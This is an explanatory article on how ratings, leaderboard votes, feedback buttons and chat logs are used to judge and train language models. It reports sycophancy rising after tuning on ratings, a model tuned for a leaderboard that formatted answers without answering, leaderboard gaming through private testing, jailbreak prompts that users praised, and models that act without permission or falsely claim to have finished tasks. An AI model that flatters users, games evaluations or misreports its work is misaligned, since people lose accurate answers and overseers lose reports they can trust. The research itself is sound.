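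But GPT-4.1's large errors had patterns. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which its prediction was off by at least two points. The prediction was too high in 39 of them. In 23 of those, the company's assistant had been fluent and polite but hadn't completed the customer's request. One customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering other guidance. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4 and the customer gave a 1. The prediction was too low in the other 44 chats. In 29 of those, the problem remained unsolved but the customer didn't blame the assistant, often because it had passed the case to someone who could help.

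If the company trained its assistant on these predictions, it could reward polite replies that leave the task unfinished and penalize honest referrals to a human. The correlation rises to 0.91 without the 83 chats, but removing the largest errors would improve any prediction. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that the higher correlation does not validate the model, because nobody has shown that the model can recognize those chats in advance. Only about 6% of the company's customers left any rating, so the model's accuracy for the rest is unknown.

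Asking an AI judge narrower questions can improve its predictions. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model that had to rate user satisfaction directly did worse than predicting the average score every time. Its answers correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.2, even after the researchers adjusted them for each human judge's habits. When the researchers asked the model eight narrower questions and trained a small system to combine the answers for each judge, the predictions explained about three quarters of the variation in the ratings. This method needs ratings from the people whose judgments it predicts.

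Personalized answers are harder for an outsider to rate because their quality depends on the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that recruited annotators judged personalized responses to be no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while AI judges widely rated them as better. This result doesn't show what the users themselves would have preferred, but it suggests that AI judges overrate visible signs of personalization, such as a mention of the user's job.

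In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) paid 21 computer science researchers to try a tool that profiles its user from research papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. The participants brought their own papers and questions. They said they were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. The team identified nine common faults in the rest, none of which their automated tests had measured. For example, the profiles overstated what a participant knew, and some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much.

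The researchers then gave four AI judges the same material that the participants had seen, with definitions of the faults and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the participant had been satisfied. To make the test hard, the researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right two thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better than that. Other prompts or more training data might produce a better judge.

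Some of the participants' reasons were not in the material. They disliked some accurate statements about their work because they considered them unimportant, and rejected sensible suggestions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

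## What paid labels and volunteer votes reward

Few developers can ask both a user and an outsider about the same conversation, but many have large collections of paid raters' labels and volunteers' votes that show which response won. Researchers can look for features that winning responses share and check whether paid raters and volunteers favor the same ones.

### Finding the features that win

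Researchers used to pick a feature in advance, such as length or flattery, and test whether raters liked it, so they could find only what they had thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, introduced a method, WIMHF for short, that discovers the features from the data:

1. Software turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's.
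2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to match something a person would recognize, such as the use of emojis.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a few words. The researchers keep the feature only if a second model, given just the description, can tell which responses in other pairs have more of it.
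4. A regression estimates how well the feature predicts the rater's choice.

The regression has the form

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γx)

where z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, x is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. As in the Bradley–Terry model, σ turns a number into a probability. Including x means that β reflects the feature's link with winning among responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a difference in win rate. A difference of 19 percentage points for formatting means that a formatted response would beat an otherwise similar plain one about 60% of the time.

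The features predicted choices fairly well, achieving about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, annotators also explained their choices in writing. At least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These are correlations, so a rater may have chosen a response for something that tends to accompany the feature rather than for the feature itself. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the results apply to more subjective conversations.

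### Where paid raters and volunteers differ

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets and concentrated on five of them:

| Dataset | Who chose | Examples, with the difference in win rate in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7; expressing uncertainty, −14; going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Neutral, formal tone, +9; declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic, −14 |
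| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset, +17; emphasis on sustainability, −34 |
| LMArena | Volunteers | Headings, lists and bold text, +19; refusing a request, −31 |
| Reddit | Forum voters | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, +10; slang and informal language, +7 |

Raters and voters consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked informality most. In general, preferences in the two volunteer datasets differed from those in the three datasets from recruited people.

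Pay may not be the reason these datasets differ on jokes and tone. The recruited people also started their own conversations, while Reddit's voters read replies to someone else's post, so comparing the two groups doesn't compare users with outsiders. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to discuss their values, which invites a more serious tone than a question typed into a public website for fun. Still, a developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, trains a model on contradictory preferences.

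Labels can only reveal preferences about qualities that differ between responses. If every response in a dataset is polite, for example, its labels can't show whether raters care about politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting "diverse values". PRISM's responses therefore differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the subject at all. Community Alignment's responses were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

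The same problem can make a preference easy to misread. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavored responses about sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize the topic even when a user asks about it.

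The votes against refusals are more worrying. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested whether it could pick out safe responses. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, its accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other abilities hardly changed. The votes probably reflected what those users wanted accurately, so the reason to override them is the harm the answers could do.

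### PRISM and the choice of whom to ask

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to describe their backgrounds and values and then talk to chatbots. Up to four models answered each person's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the favorite. The dataset is unusual in linking every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, though participants did not always repeat their own scores. Nobody gave them guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they were closer to ordinary users than InstructGPT's raters were. But they took part for the money, and the researchers asked them to bring up their values or a controversy in four of their six conversations.

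The participants were born in 75 countries. They included 300 people from the UK and 300 from the US, chosen to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced very different winners. Topic affected the ranking too. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything.

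Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the model tended to suit other Americans less well than one chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population went up, but people who weren't white were worse off. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the US was people's favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared among their four options.

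The researchers also applied their ranking method to volunteer votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the volunteer votes, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. But the volunteers asked more about coding and other practical tasks, and PRISM's models had been told to keep answers under about 50 words, which leaves little room for headings and lists. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from who was rating.

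### What a model learns from PRISM's ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants in 2025 to test the effects of training a model on their ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model and tuned one copy on everyone's PRISM ratings. A second copy also adapted to each person's own ratings, and a third received a written description of the participant instead of any training. Each person talked to all four models, including the original, without knowing which was which, and rated them out of 100.

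The copy tuned on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the original model, and the personalized copy scored 5.8 points higher. The version with the written description scored 3.6 points lower, mostly because its answers were shorter. So the ratings predicted what the same people would like two years later, in new conversations and even on a topic the training data had not covered. Personalization added only about 1.5 points to the gain from tuning on everyone's ratings.

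Training also had effects that are less clearly good. Answers became longer, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose it. An AI judge scored the tuned models about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for "relationship-seeking", which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. Among answers of equal length, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. An extra point for specific, tailored content went with a rating 4.9 points higher, about twice as much, but training increased the two qualities by roughly equal amounts. Training on feedback from live products, not only on paid ratings, can make a model more sycophantic.

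In 72% of cases, the model participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most to subscribe to. Their behavior during the conversations, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they wrote, matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time. Picking at random from four models would match it 25% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile. When it read the participant's actual conversations, its average scores for the four models correlated at 0.99 with people's, although it reversed the order of the top two, which were close. But it identified the individual's favorite in only 40% of cases. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time, so noise in people's answers explains only part of GPT-4o's errors.

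### Public leaderboards

The volunteer votes come from Arena (previously Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a site that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls it a tie. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the voters as a large community of model enthusiasts. They write their own prompts, as users do, but some of those prompts are probably meant to test the models rather than to get answers the voters need.

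Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them, ignoring ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking on November 23, 2026, with 1527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. A 24-point lead means that Gemini would win about 53% of votes against either Claude model. Voters either see little difference between these models or disagree about which is better, and a small bias toward one style could reorder them.

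Selective submission is one possible source of bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes and found that a few companies tested many versions of a model privately and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If the versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the best of 27 would score about 20 points too high on average, nearly the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026.

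The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names to show that luck affects scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the two scores did not really differ. That is true, but it also means a company can gain several places by chance. Arena also said that its testing policy was public and open to every developer, and that the size of the gain in the paper's simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested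 more than ten versions at once, it would mark the resulting model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

New votes remove luck, but a version that Arena's voters like more keeps its advantage, and private testing helps companies find that version. Arena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers identify their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely Arena's voters resemble the model's eventual users. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI rather than people judged the answers in this test. The result still suggests that a model can improve on the kind of prompts Arena gets without improving much elsewhere.

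Voters' taste in style is another source of bias. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues of 51 people, nearly all of them technical, 92% said they judged models by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the answer fitted their work. But correctness is harder to judge at a glance than formatting such as headings and bold text. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so benefits from doubts about volunteers, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer had invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI also describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. When asked about the time, it responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

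*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, rather than how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. It bases this mainly on Singh and colleagues' findings, which concern private testing and access to data, not persuasiveness. The evidence on formatting and refusals supports the criticism more directly. When Movva and colleagues reversed the unsafe votes and recalculated the scores of 30 models, 16 scores moved by at least 50 points, so one kind of questionable preference can change the ranking substantially.

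In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as votes. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that a new alignment ranking covers whether models act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Voters can easily miss these failures. The same article reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and that it sells detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Its independence therefore matters more now than when it was a university project.

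### Choices made during real work

Itzhak and colleagues asked people how they test models, and one of the most common answers was trying tasks from their own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers who were testing models this way. Its free extension for a popular code editor showed two suggested completions, one above the other in random order. Programmers pressed one key to insert the top suggestion or another to insert the bottom one, and the researchers counted the choice as a vote. Programmers could also ignore both and keep typing. They weren't paid, but they got free access to leading models.

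Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers calculated how closely the resulting ranking correlated with others:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes on coding prompts | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena votes on all prompts | 0.48 |
| Three standard coding tests | 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 |

Volunteers' votes on a chat website therefore predicted programmers' choices better than automated tests did. But with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and some comparisons covered fewer than ten models. The models are also obsolete now, so the rankings themselves are of little interest.

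Only 40% of coding prompts on Chatbot Arena included any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in existing code, whereas most requests in the editor did. Models' win rates varied most between kinds of task, such as building a website and designing an algorithm, and least between programming languages. Giving raters realistic tasks may therefore help a developer predict programmers' choices more than covering more languages would.

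A choice in the editor affects the person making it, while a vote in a chat window may not. But the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, before most programmers could have run the code. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions measure whether the code stays in the project. The extension had served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and nearly all of them led to no vote. People were less likely to choose either suggestion when responses were slow.

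Newer leaderboards apply the idea to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Computer Agent Arena* lets a person give two anonymous agents the same instruction on identical cloud computers and compare what they did. It has collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents using feedback from people's working sessions. It estimates how much each model improves the results, separately from the other models and tools the agent uses. The ranking therefore depends less on a single vote, though someone's behavior during a session still may not show whether the finished work was good.

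### Upvotes and what models expect people to like

Forum votes are a much larger record of what people respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. Because a popular question attracts more votes for all its answers, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

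Another model scored the human and AI answers for logic (explicit claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). On a sample, its scores correlated with those of human judges at 0.87 to 0.94.

When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the human answers, votes were associated mainly with emotion and expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. The researchers also used the AI answers to derive a rule for predicting an answer's vote level, then applied it to the human answers. For four families of models, the correlation between predicted and real levels was between −0.04 and −0.10, so the patterns in the models' answers did not help predict which human answers had been popular.

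This study compares models' assumptions with forum votes. It includes no paid raters judging the same answers, and most of its voters are reading someone else's question, so it doesn't measure the gap between raters and users. A joke can get more votes than the answer that solved the asker's problem. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and how many followers its writer had, and ranking answers within a question doesn't remove those two effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat votes as a sign of engagement rather than a direct measure of preference.

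Another of their results shows that people comparing two answers don't always choose the one that more closely resembles what forums upvote. The researchers developed a way to cut excessive explanation from AI answers, which brought the answers about 54% closer to human ones on their measures. People who compared the edited answers with matched human answers from the forums preferred the AI's 67% of the time, although they more often thought the forum answers were written by a person. The comparison didn't include the unedited AI answers, so it can't show that the editing made them more appealing.

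## What feedback buttons and conversation logs record

Unlike people who vote on a leaderboard or a forum, most users of an AI assistant never set out to judge its answers, so the developer tries to infer what they thought from what they did. A deployment signal is anything users do in a live product that the developer reads as feedback, such as pressing a thumbs-up button or coming back the next day.

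### What each signal can mean

| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user liked or disliked the answer | A friendly goodbye, or annoyance at something else, such as a usage limit |
| Choosing one of two responses | The chosen response is better | A quick click to get back to the conversation |
| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear, or the answer helped the user ask a better question |
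| Thanks or a complaint in the next message | The answer succeeded or failed | Politeness, or a change of mind about what to ask for |
| Copying the answer | The answer was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere, or show a friend how bad it is |
| Reading slowly or to the end | The answer was interesting | The answer was confusing, or the user was looking for errors |
| Returning the next day | The user was satisfied | Habit, dependence, an employer's choice of software, or a problem that is still unsolved |

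Someone who leaves after one answer without giving feedback may have found what they needed or given up. Search engines can reduce this ambiguity by mixing results from two rankings and comparing the clicks on each, but a chatbot usually shows only one answer. When PRISM's participants returned in 2025, their behavior during conversations matched their stated favorite model only slightly more often than chance.

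### How the worse answer can collect more approval

Few users press the buttons. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That would matter less if those users were a random sample, but an answer can affect whether people react as well as whether they are satisfied:

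share who approve = share satisfied × share of satisfied users who react

Suppose that answer A satisfies 80% of users, and 0.1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up. Answer B satisfies only 60%, but it ends with a warm farewell, and 0.2% of its satisfied users react. A million users of each would produce these results:

| | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 800,000 | 800 | 0.08% |
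| Answer B | 600,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% |

B collects 50% more approvals while satisfying 200,000 fewer people. More data would not correct this. The farewell is a realistic example, since Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common.

Counting thumbs-down as well can help, but not always. If 0.1% of the dissatisfied users of each answer complain, A gets 200 complaints and B gets 400. Then 80% of A's ratings and 75% of B's are positive, which ranks the answers correctly. But if the farewell also makes dissatisfied users half as likely to complain, B gets only 200 complaints and 86% of its ratings are positive. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react to each answer, which the buttons don't record. Asking a random sample of users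 directly could help if most of them replied.

### Turning follow-up messages into preference pairs

Developers can learn from a user's follow-up message what was wrong with an answer, which they can't learn from a thumbs-down. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such messages into training data, starting with 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

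1. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a complaint about a factual error.
2. It summarized what the user seemed to want, for example a shorter and more direct answer.
3. The answer that had drawn the complaint became the rejected response in a preference pair.
4. GPT-4 wrote a new answer to the same request, with the summary and an instruction to be safe. This became the preferred response.

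About 13% of the conversations contained a signal of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 of them and satisfaction in 5,447, so the data over-represent dissatisfied users. GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human annotators at 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The method produced 20,281 pairs of responses. Shi and colleagues also made versions in which the model they were training wrote both responses.

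Training on WildFeedback's GPT-4 pairs raised the small model Phi 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training it instead on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 wrote two responses and picked the better one, raised the win rate to 32.5%, so most of the gain was possible without any user feedback. Another small model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with the UltraFeedback pairs (40.6%) than with WildFeedback's GPT-4 pairs (39.4%).

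The researchers also tested the models on 540 requests from users whose conversations they had kept out of training. With GPT-4 again as the judge, a Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the researchers also gave GPT-4 a summary of what the user had wanted, the WildFeedback model's win rate rose to 50.8%. GPT-4's judgments matched those of human annotators 57% of the time in this kind of comparison, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

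These results suggest that complaints contain some information that GPT-4's preferences lack. They don't show that users' feedback is better than paid raters' labels, because neither training set included labels from paid raters. The users who complained also never saw the new answers, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred them.

### Informative about users, noisy for training

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out a mistake with or without correcting it, or asked for missing detail. Refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses, so they were not the main cause of complaints.

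Users rarely praised the model, and their praise was sometimes a bad training signal. Many of the Chatbot Arena prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Rewarding every praised answer in training would therefore reward some answers to those attempts.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, giving it either the complaint or only the original request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons. Vicuna, when trained on WildChat conversations, scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and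 more complex requests from real users, using the complaints lowered the score in all four comparisons. Mistral's score with WildChat data dropped from 51.7 to 31.8.

One possible reason is that WildBench's requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The scoring method may also have contributed. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewrite for Chatbot Arena requests, it scored the one written with knowledge of the user's complaint higher only 19% of the time, but this rose to 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the axis has no label, a judge who sees only the first request has no reason to reward adding one.

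In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such judges hide the value of feedback. They had a model insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, the model removed the condition "inactive" from a command to delete a website's inactive users, so the command would delete every user. Other models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without simulated user feedback about the error. The researchers also used 1,000 real complaints.

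| Model and data | Fixed the problem without feedback | Fixed it with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge compared the large model's attempts to fix the inserted errors with and without feedback. It preferred the attempt without feedback 38% of the time and the one with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Even when only the attempt with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 55% of the time for inserted errors and 34% for real complaints. A command that deletes every user can still look like a good answer, so a paid rater who sees only the original request could make the same mistake.

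The evidence from inserted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. The researchers used another AI judge to decide whether an attempt had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed well with human annotations for inserted errors (0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Someone who complains may also be wrong or want something other users don't. A model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but training on it could lead an AI system to make all its pasta recipes vegan.

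Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new answers or preference pairs. Their method gives the model the user's follow-up message and calculates how it changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer:

signal = log [P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token, given the conversation)]

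Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If a token in the explanation had a probability of 0.40 before the objection and 0.02 after it, the signal is log(0.05), or about −3, and training makes that token less likely. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, the probabilities should barely change, so the question should have little effect on training.

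The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 of WildFeedback's conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, but mostly by small amounts, such as from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on difficult math and coding prompts. The conversations therefore contain a usable signal, but these tests don't measure whether the people who had those conversations would be happier with the new models.

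### Estimating which users paid attention

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. The users know what they need, but they have no obligation to read both responses, and the company can't make them repeat a comparison to check their consistency. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of different quality. People who read carefully should choose the better model more often than people who click at random:

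P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose model A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 in about 31, and a user who clicks at random in about 25.

An algorithm called expectation–maximization starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users. It estimates each person's attentiveness from their votes, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The developer can then discard the votes of the least attentive users.

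Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. Filtering did not help when the two responses came from the same model, because attentive and random users both chose each side half the time.

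The simulation assumed that every attentive user has the same chance, μ, of preferring A. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, even if they read carefully. The company also can't estimate a user's attentiveness from votes alone without knowing μ. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly clicking at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. The company would then be keeping the users who agree with its own experts, and could lose the information it wanted about how users' tastes differ.

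### Mouse movements and eye tracking

Chang and colleagues tested signals that don't require users to press anything. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to pick topics from a list, ask chatbots at least three questions about each, and rate the answers. Software used a webcam to estimate where each worker was looking, and recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. After removing poor-quality work, the researchers had 1,336 tasks from 59 people.

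In 695 comparisons of two answers shown side by side, models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using the same data they later tested the model on. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movements contributed more than eye movements.

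Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them, but the page layout also affected their behavior. When answers were long, workers' mouse movements closely matched their eye movements because they had to scroll. The match was weak for short answers. Workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. A developer who resized the text box could therefore change the recorded behavior even if the answers stayed the same.

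The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted choices, and an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and using predictions from text and mouse movements, without eye movements, raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' stated choices raised it by 0.11, but the method was slightly different, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than asking does.

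These workers were paid, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and knew they would rate what they read. A user at home may skim an excellent answer because the first line answered their question. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Thumbs ratings of potentially harmful conversations

All of these methods try to recover what users approve of, which can differ from what serves them later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call this "disempowerment potential" and distinguish three kinds:

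- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms a user's unfounded belief that their family and the police are conspiring against them.
- **Distorted value judgments:** Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude writes a user's romantic messages word for word and the user sends them.

The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them directly. A small Claude model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but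 in less than 1% of those about software.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing even though the main comparisons put them in different groups.

To measure users' approval, the researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. The pattern held across subjects, so it didn't arise simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

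The correlation doesn't show that users liked the distortion. The classification counts flattering agreement as a sign of potential distortion, and users may have given high ratings for the warmth or attention. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rely heavily on Claude may also rate it more generously or be more likely to leave a rating. Finally, a conversation with potential for harm may not have caused any. For example, a user whose partner really is abusive may benefit from being told so.

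The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief still had an above-average share of thumbs-up. Those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments had a much lower share, but the researchers often recognized these because the user expressed regret, such as by complaining that a message Claude had written "wasn't me", and a user who has just done that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who don't notice they were misled have no reason to press thumbs-down, so developers can't detect that kind of harm from the buttons.

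Training on thumbs ratings could therefore reward disempowering answers, a risk related to the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected responses were about as disempowering as average, so the reward model neither strongly favored disempowering answers, as the thumbs ratings might suggest, nor did much to filter them out.

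### What logs remove and what they add

Logs from a live product remove two of the main differences between raters and users. Users write their own prompts for their own goals, and they don't follow rating guidelines or earn money for each judgment. Their feedback is better timed than raters' judgments only when they try the answer before reacting, as when a programmer runs the code and then reports that it fails.

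A developer who relies on feedback buttons loses control over who answers. If older users rarely press the buttons, the log can under-represent them even when they make up half the audience.

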